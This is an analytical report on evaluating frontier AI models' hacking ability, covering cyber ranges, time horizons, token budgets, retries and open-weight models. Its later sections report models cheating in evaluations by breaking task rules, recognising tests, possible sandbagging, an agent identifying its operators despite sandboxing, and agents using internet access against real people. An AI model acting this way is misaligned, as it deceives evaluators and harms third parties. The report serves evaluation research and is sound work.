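
The faster trend doesn't depend on any one model. AISI found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, which would put the one-year figure between about 84 and 122 minutes. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

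Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, though AISI can't say by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, despite the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI applies to keep results comparable over the years. If a model succeeds at the longest tasks, its success curve never falls to 80% within the data, so any figure for its time horizon is a guess about longer tasks that AISI hasn't built. AISI also had few human timings for the six tasks, so even their lengths are uncertain.

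The time people need for a task is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. Mythos Preview never failed the six longest tasks, yet it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert puzzles, even with twenty times as many tokens. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

Models took over a whole network much sooner than the trend implied, even allowing for differences between the tests. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the time horizon would take nearly two and a half years to grow from 16 minutes to 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones about half a year after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, because Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, well short of 80%, and AISI allowed far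 more tokens on the network.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, partly because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests. To check the claim, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. The benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, and the index supports Anthropic's claim about that skill. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

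The two models had looked alike for two reasons. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Others had used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because no unsaturated benchmark measured it. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws, and a bigger search would find more flaws even with an older model. Software that people and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly provides the best test of whether a better model or a bigger search explains the rise. In one such program, curl, which is very widely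 used for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

Later results suggest that models have also improved at finding flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which earlier AI models had already checked, according to OpenAI figures reported by 凤凰网. As with curl, the result may reflect a harder search rather than a more skilled model. On a separate test of finding flaws in web applications without seeing their code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra found 32.0%. This is better evidence of a difference in skill because both models were given the same task.

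Attackers without access to the best models can use open-weight ones, which Epoch AI's index also covers. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

### From puzzles to campaigns

One reason to take puzzle scores seriously is that their rise gave early warning of what models would later do on networks. In late 2025, Irregular reported that models which did very well on bounded tasks still struggled in large, open-ended environments. They could choose a sensible next command but couldn't keep track of a network or change strategy when a route was blocked. Within months Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, and by December 2026 two OpenAI models had solved the harder Zero Energy.

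Puzzle scores may have served as a warning only indirectly, though, because the same improvements raised both those scores and network results. According to The Decoder, AISI regards hacking ability as largely a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and autonomy. If so, puzzle scores would be a less reliable guide to a model trained specially on puzzles, since that training might do little for the rest of a campaign.

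A more basic problem is that every puzzle has a solution, so an agent should keep trying until its budget runs out. An attacker on a real network can't assume this and has to decide when to give up on one machine and try another. Newer tests partly correct for this. Perhaps a third of ExploitGym's flaws have no solution of the required kind, and the designers don't know exactly which ones, so Opus 4.7 may sometimes have been right to stop early. But the agent still works on one assigned target, with no others to try if it gives up.

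Puzzles also end when the agent finds the flag, which on a network may only mean gaining a foothold. In figures collected by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had near-perfect scores on Cybench and CyberGym but finished only 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a longer, private test by Irregular in which the agent has to complete a whole scenario. The later Mythos 5 finished 36.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, finished none.

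Exploitation tests are most informative about attacks on networks where attackers have no easier option. On other networks, an attacker can often get further with a stolen password than with a sophisticated exploit.

None of these tests includes an opponent. In ExploitGym, the agent can have the target reset after a failed attempt, as often as the time limit allows. A method that works on the fortieth try earns the same credit as one that works on the first. Irregular has suggested adding challenges in which the agent must reach its goal without setting off alerts, which would at least penalize failed attempts that trigger them.

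## Whether models can carry an attack through a whole simulated network

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can combine the skills that puzzles test separately. In 2026 AISI published results from five ranges. No model had completed any of them at the start of the year, but by December two OpenAI models had completed the hardest range in every run that finished. None of the five ranges had an active defender, so the results apply to networks that nobody is monitoring.

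### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four subnets (sections partly closed off from one another). The agent starts with access to the network. AISI's designers built in a 32-step attack path, from first exploration to control of the whole network. They estimate that the path would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 later finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four publicly released closed models had completed the range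 by the summer, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about how well the model could attack industrial systems. The newer version completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could sometimes handle the industrial part too.

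Results on both ranges are better evidence that models can execute an attack than that they can plan one. The agent has to work out each step and keep track of what it has found, but the designers have made sure that a route exists and that each step leads to another.

### Steps completed and attacks completed

AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of attacks it finishes, and models with similar averages can differ in how often they finish. The Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6, but it finished once in ten attempts and Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos Preview's average of 22 was raised by three runs that completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

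The average also depends on where the difficult steps are. Suppose a model can always do 31 of the 32 steps but gets past the remaining one 30% of the time. It will complete 30% of its attacks wherever that step comes, but it will average about 12 steps if the hard step is the fifth and about 30 if it is the thirtieth.

Averages are still useful for comparing models that never finish, which is one reason to report partial results, as AgentCyberRange also recommends. It is harder to estimate harm from them, because an attacker who stops at step 22 of a real intrusion may already have the documents they wanted, or nothing of value.

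How often a model completes the whole attack depends heavily on how reliably it completes each step. If each of the 32 steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds 52% of the time (0.98 to the power of 32). At 95% per step, it succeeds only 19% of the time. Completing 3 attempts in 10 requires about 96.3% per step, and completing 6 in 10 requires about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step could therefore double the number of completed attacks, which may partly explain why range results have risen so abruptly.

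However, an agent that fails a step can usually try again, so the 96.3% figure is better understood as the chance that it eventually gets past a step, rather than the chance that a single try works. Suppose each try has only a 50% chance of working. With five tries per step, the agent would get past a step about 97% of the time and complete 36% of its attacks. With ten tries per step, it would complete 97% of them. An agent that fails on half its tries can therefore still complete nearly every attack, provided that it notices its failures and they have no other consequences.

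Retries help much less if the agent fails for the same reason each time. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model that stalls like this may lack the skill for that step or may be unable to sustain a long plan. More attempts would do little about a missing skill, but a fresh run might help if the model had only lost track of its plan.

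### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to Constantin. The designers listed the ways an attacker might plausibly get in and chose defences to match, a process called threat modelling. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a path that nobody planted on purpose.

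Zero Energy had no planted path, so its designers could not be sure that the range had a solution. The agent had no guarantee of one either, so it had to decide which parts of the network to spend time on and when to abandon an idea. This makes Zero Energy a much better test of planning than The Last Ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which AISI carried out between 10 and 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released the model. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run.

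News coverage focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median run took about three times as long and cost about three times as much, at 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

Some reports said the model had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9 objects that this compares the time taken to break into the network with the time taken to build it. The useful comparison would be with the time skilled human attackers need to break into the same network.

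GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy suggests that the new ability was finding a route unaided. Sol could already sustain a long series of actions along a planted route, since it came close to completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's reading of an AISI chart. It failed on Zero Energy probably because it could not find a route for itself, though AISI has not ruled out that it merely ran out of time or tokens.

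AISI found that the two Astra models experimented on the network, built some of their own tools and repaired others. The repairs are direct evidence of recovery from error, because an agent that repairs a broken tool has detected a failure, found its cause and resumed the job. GPT-6 Astra's long runs are further evidence, since half of them took more than 42 hours and still succeeded, which shows that the model continued despite slow progress.

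These failures, though, were in the agent's own ideas and tools. No security team was there to remove its access or close a route, so the agent never had to recover from a defender's actions. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

Because of the configuration error, the agents began with a foothold but without login credentials. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would have got in from outside, but the evidence about moving through a network is still largely valid. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start from outside separately from those that start with a foothold.

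AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. Later results from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, give a rough idea. Like Sol, it came close to completing The Last Ones, but it failed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy.

### How much ten or twelve runs can show

Each run through a simulated network is slow, so evaluators seldom test a model more than about a dozen times. With so few runs, luck has a large effect on the score. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that the result doesn't rule out.

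For 3 completions in 10, the interval runs from 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would complete three or more of ten attacks about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would complete three or fewer about as rarely. An attacker who used the model against 30 networks like The Last Ones would take over about two at the low end of the interval and about 20 at the high end.

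For 12 successes in 12 runs, the interval is 74% to 100%. A model that succeeds 74% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about once in 40 sets. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, which gives an interval of 72% to 100%. Counting its interrupted twelfth run as a failure would lower the bottom of that interval to about 62%, which is still a high success rate for a complete network takeover.

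Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the older version in three. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had not.

All these intervals concern repeated runs on one network. They don't measure how success would vary between networks, and neither would more runs on the same range. GPT-6.2 Astra could succeed in all 12 runs on Zero Energy even if it could take over only a quarter of the company networks built to the same standard, as long as Zero Energy was in that quarter. To estimate the share of networks at risk, evaluators would need many different ranges, each of which might take months to build.

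### What the developers' own tests add

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating, which it later gave the model.

Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra helps to explain the jump on Zero Energy. On short challenges that simulate parts of a network attack, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. Sol was therefore already good at the separate skills, and its failure on Zero Energy probably had more to do with finding a route and connecting the steps. The models differed more in finding and exploiting flaws, where Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. Astra was barely better at evasion, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%, which a range without active defenders would not reveal.

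Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but AISI says its results show that the Astra models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. Both statements can be true because the targets differ. Irregular's hardest challenges are real products with their normal defences. Zero Energy is a network of many machines, where an attacker can combine several modest weaknesses, and its software lacked the latest updates. A company network may resemble either kind of target, depending on how well its staff maintain it.

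There is less evidence about other leading developers. For Anthropic, the nearest equivalent is Mythos 5's result on CyScenarioBench, where it finished just over a third of runs, but the company has since released stronger models. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover neither those models nor any of Google's. The results therefore show what the best tested models can do, but not that OpenAI is ahead of its rivals.

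### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by matching an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that scored about the same, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The gap was wider on networks than on short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. The difference was larger for V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was comparable to Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, so judging it by its short-task scores would have overestimated its ability to attack a network. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models even when Anthropic released it. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence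 because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

V4-Pro's great advantage was price. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Opus model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro's failures were mostly bad luck, but not if it always stalled at the same step.

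In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, even though it was poor at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. A model can thus sometimes take over a weakly defended network without being able to write the most powerful kind of exploit.

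Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5 on three newer ranges, including Zero Energy. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks.

Doing Life, the easiest of the three, is a small company network with basic protection, including antivirus software on every machine. The agent starts inside and has to follow a planted path of 23 steps. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 20 steps, while Mythos 5 finished 2 of 10 and averaged 19. Each model's failed attempts must therefore have averaged 18 or 19 steps. When the agent failed, it had usually already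 got through most of the network.

Doing Life Advanced is harder because the agent starts outside the network with no login credentials. The designers give it one way in, a vulnerable website that they deliberately exposed. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this range once in 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21 of 23. Kimi's one success took it from outside the simulated network to the end of the attack, including the stage that Zero Energy's configuration error left untested.

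Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for the failed runs. If those cost the same, one success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the much harder Zero Energy was $168, and none of its runs there failed. An attacker who could use either model can therefore pay more per success with the one that is cheaper per run.

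Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy in 12 attempts each. AISI concluded that neither can compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail 12 times in a row in about 3% of cases. But GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its attempts, and that difference is far too large to be luck. If two models were equally good, the odds against one completing all 12 runs and the other completing none would be more than a million to one.

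| Range | Model | Completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
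| Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Mythos 5 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 0 of 12 | 0–26% |
| Zero Energy | Mythos 5 | 0 of 12 | 0–26% |

The intervals for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 overlap almost entirely on every range they share. That is consistent with equal ability, but ten runs each are too few to detect a sizeable difference, as AISI acknowledges. The models' average step counts were also close, which supports AISI's reading because the averages use information from every run.

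Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the gap stayed within the July estimate. In July, AISI had warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Mythos 5 came after those jumps, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest open-weight models can repeat them on much the same schedule.

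OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, the first to match Astra and solve Zero Energy would arrive between March and June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from only a few models, but it agrees with AISI's expectation that open-weight models will probably gain the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

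## How the set-up of a test changes its result

To test models on The Last Ones and Zero Energy, AISI had to decide how much text an agent could process, what software it would work through and whether it could use the internet. Different choices would have given the same models different scores. Most of the factors that evaluators have measured lower the score, so published results tend to understate what a model can do on the task tested. Others raise it, which can mislead anyone who treats the score as a forecast of a real attack.

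### Token budgets

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for a run on a range, but only 2.5 million for each of the shorter tasks in its time-horizon measurements. AISI accepts that the lower cap understates what models can do, but without it recent models succeed so often that their time horizons cannot be calculated. GPT-5.5 reliably solved all but one of the long tasks under the cap, and it solved that one on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

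Until recently, larger token budgets made little difference to test results, because agents given more tokens mostly lost track of their work or repeated their mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how this changed with the models released from November 2025. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner Irregular let agents take 1,000 turns, each a round of acting and seeing the result. Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more and made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. With 50 million tokens instead of 10 million, agents solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

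In AISI's data, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would judge the model almost harmless at a task it could complete nearly one time in three with the larger budget. But at that rate, further gains require much larger budgets, and going from 30% to 60% would take more than 2 billion tokens.

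The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released in the year to July 2026, the growth trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, this would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because it exceeds the longest task AISI had in May, which took an expert 12 hours.

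A low token limit makes results least reliable for long tasks, which are the ones that most resemble a campaign. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. The pattern held when AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful agents don't explain it. No model AISI had tested by July could complete The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A campaign that would take an expert weeks might need more than the 100 million tokens AISI allows, although newer models may need fewer tokens than the ones behind these estimates.

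Most models were still improving even at the larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 of AISI's puzzles and five models on The Last Ones. On the puzzles, all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, though the paper used a low threshold, counting any gain above one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it lacked the skill to go further, and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

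More tokens don't help on every task. On one set of software-engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled an already generous token budget and gained only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. Hacking often allows this, because the agent can see whether an exploit worked.

Large token budgets are a bigger expense for evaluators than for attackers, because evaluators have to pay for many tasks and repeated runs. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive cost less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. At $10 a run, testing a single model five times on each of 71 puzzles would cost an evaluator $3,550.

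### Scaffolds and model versions

A large token budget helps only if the scaffold lets the agent use it well. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, in some cases about 200,000 tokens, so an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens would soon be unable to see its early work. The scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used addresses this by having the model write summaries to replace older parts of the record. They deliberately kept their methods simple, so their results show the minimum that models can do with a large budget.

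AISI's scaffold for short tasks is also simple, and AISI staff once gained nearly 10 percentage points from two weeks of work on a scaffold. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because the software that gives a model tools and memory can greatly amplify what the model does. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the effect AISI measured, though smaller, is in the same direction. The size of the effect today is hard to estimate, because AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's in its work on larger budgets.

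Attackers differ in the scaffolds they can build or obtain. A well-funded spy agency could probably improve on AISI's set-up, but a criminal with a cheap model and a borrowed tool might do worse than AISI did, so the published score could overstate what that criminal can do.

Scores also depend on which version of a model the evaluators received. Developers keep training a model after they first share it, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the April one. AISI concluded that a model's ability can jump notably without a new release. Tests before release may therefore understate what the product can do by the time customers get it. Two scores published under one name may also belong to different versions. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, used the newer Mythos Preview, so their results for it don't match those in AISI's first report.

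### Success over several attempts

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator could truthfully report different chances of success from this result, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, that is 30% for one attempt, about 66% for three and about 97% for ten.

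The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that a model can always take over 30% of company networks and can never take over the rest. Its average success rate is still 30%, but three attempts at one network are no better than one. Real results probably fall between these two extremes. The small number of runs adds uncertainty. The true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, for which the formula gives a chance of success over three attempts of just under 20% to about 96%.

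Success over several attempts is the right measure when an attacker who fails loses only time and money. That is true of someone who develops an exploit on their own copy of a program, where the target can't see the failures. It is also roughly true of a criminal who has a list of hundreds of companies and doesn't care which one they break into, because failing on one company's network doesn't prevent success on another.

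On a single monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose half of all failures lead them to shut the attacker out permanently. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt would then succeed within three attempts 44% of the time instead of 66%, and even unlimited attempts would raise that only to about 46%. If every failure had that effect, the figure would be 30%, because only the first attempt would count. A spy who wants one ministry's files is closer to this case than to that of the criminal with the long list.

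An attacker with a fixed budget also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. On The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million would have failed every time with any model AISI had tested by July, because none of them could finish with so few tokens. More generally, McFadyen and colleagues found that extra attempts helped most with plain question-answering and least with tasks in which the agent changes a computer system as it goes along, as it would in an attack.

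Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, which divides the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget it is very high, because almost no attempt finishes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators use the low point to choose a budget. The low point is a sensible guide to what an economical attacker would spend, but testing only at that budget can understate the most a model can do, because a few hard tasks may be solvable only with larger, less economical budgets.

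### Refusals and hints

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. In a long test, even rare refusals can lower the score a lot. If a model had a 2% chance of refusing each step of a 32-step attack, and each refusal ended the run, nearly half of its runs would fail because of refusals alone.

Evaluators avoid most of this error by switching safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes disabling some safety filters as part of AISI's normal testing. A filter that runs as a separate program is easy to turn off, but the model may still refuse some tasks because of its training, and evaluators have to read the records of the runs to find these refusals. Any remaining refusals make the model look less capable than it is.

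The error is most misleading in comparisons between models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused forbidden cyber requests much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who tested only the public versions could easily find that Astra did worse at hacking than Sol, even though Astra is far more capable.

Hints have the opposite effect. Some are obvious, such as a description of the flaw the agent has to exploit. CyberGym and AgentCyberRange have several levels of such help. Other hints are easier to overlook, such as feedback on whether the agent has completed the task, which agents received in the AISI tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed.

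McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback outside cybersecurity. On a set of very hard exam questions, being allowed to resubmit answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they weren't. On tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, which are closer to hacking, the gains were 12 points with feedback and 8 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feedback has therefore probably inflated hacking scores only slightly. Its absence could matter more in a real campaign, where nobody tells the agent whether it has found the right documents. In a test, an evaluator's feedback would correct errors like the false claims of access in the GTG-1002 campaign.

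### Cheating and published solutions

Each of AISI's hacking tasks has a defined scope and rules against certain actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope or breaks a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat. To find cases, it had another language model read the full record of each run, and it checked this monitor against examples of cheating that its staff had identified by hand.

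All five models in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs (about 67), and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% (about 37) for Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and it thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

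These figures count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating raised any score. For GPT-5.4, the detected cases could have added at most 14 percentage points, and only if every one had worked, gone unnoticed and turned a run that would have failed into a success. The effect on AISI's published scores is probably small, because AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a result and, to the best of its knowledge, no published result includes successful cheating.

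Cheating has distorted other tests much more. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in Kouremetis's audit, more than a third of the successes involved it. So the size of the error depends a good deal on whether anyone checked the runs. Asking the models can't replace checking, because those AISI questioned described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Booz Allen scored its models from the network's logs, not from the models' claims. This guards against false claims of success, but an agent that breaks a rule and reaches the goal would still appear in the logs as a success.

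Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run in which they catch an agent cheating. They usually count it as a failure, but this can understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. Some of the forbidden actions would also be ordinary moves in a real attack, where the attacker has no rules to follow, though others work only because the task is a test.

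Published solutions that were in a model's training data inflate its scores, and this is harder to detect than an agent looking up an answer during a run, which leaves a record. The model may solve the puzzle quickly without breaking any rule, and reviewers who read the record of the run may not be able to tell memory from skill. Only private tasks rule this error out.

### Models that recognise a test

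It is difficult to hide from an AI agent that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the engineers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Hacking tests are probably even easier to recognise, since a hidden flag or a company network with no staff is a strong clue.

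It isn't clear whether recognising a test raises or lowers a model's score. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Alternatively, the model might act more boldly because nothing real seems to be at stake. That could raise its score, but would make its behaviour a poor guide to how it would act on a live network.

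A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a model that sandbags, or deliberately holds back, may leave records similar to those of a model that lacks the skill. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, which shows that it was able to.

### Cutting off the internet

AISI used to let its agents use the open internet during hacking tests. OpenAI explains that this let them find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. In July 2026, some agents used that access to act against real people and organisations, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, after it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor runs as they happened and reassessed its test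 design.

Cutting off the internet can lower a score, because an agent that can't download a tool has to build one or do without. The Astra models had no internet access on Zero Energy, so they built and repaired tools there, and a real attacker could have avoided some of that work. Cutting off the internet also prevents an agent from inflating its score by looking up published solutions. A private range has no published solutions, so cutting off access there probably lowers scores overall.

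Monitoring could also lower models' scores. If staff stop a run because the agent has strayed outside the test, they learn little about whether the agent would have reached its goal. Counting that run as a failure would make the model look weaker, and the effect would be largest for the models that stray most often.

These changes make it harder to compare results from before and after the summer. If a model tested in November beats one tested in April on the same private range, the real improvement is probably at least as large as it looks, because the later model had less help. If the later model does slightly worse, the lack of internet access alone may explain the difference. AISI could measure the effect by retesting an older model under the new rules. GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones would be a good choice because it completed the range in only some attempts, so its score could rise or fall.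 Comparisons between models on Zero Energy don't have this problem if AISI tested them all under the same rules.

Evaluators also need to confirm that agents had the intended access. According to OpenAI, Irregular meant to run some of its puzzles offline, but a configuration error left the models connected to the public internet, so those results were not offline scores.

### What a report should disclose

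AISI says some organisations now publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but that the practice is not yet consistent. Without those limits, a reader can't tell whether a model lacked the ability or ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores across a range of budgets rather than just one, and compare generations of models at matching budgets. Readers need similar disclosure about the other influences on a test's result.

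| Influence | Usual effect on the score | What a report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Small token budget | Lowers it, most of all on long tasks and for newer models | Limits on tokens, turns, time and cost; scores at several budgets |
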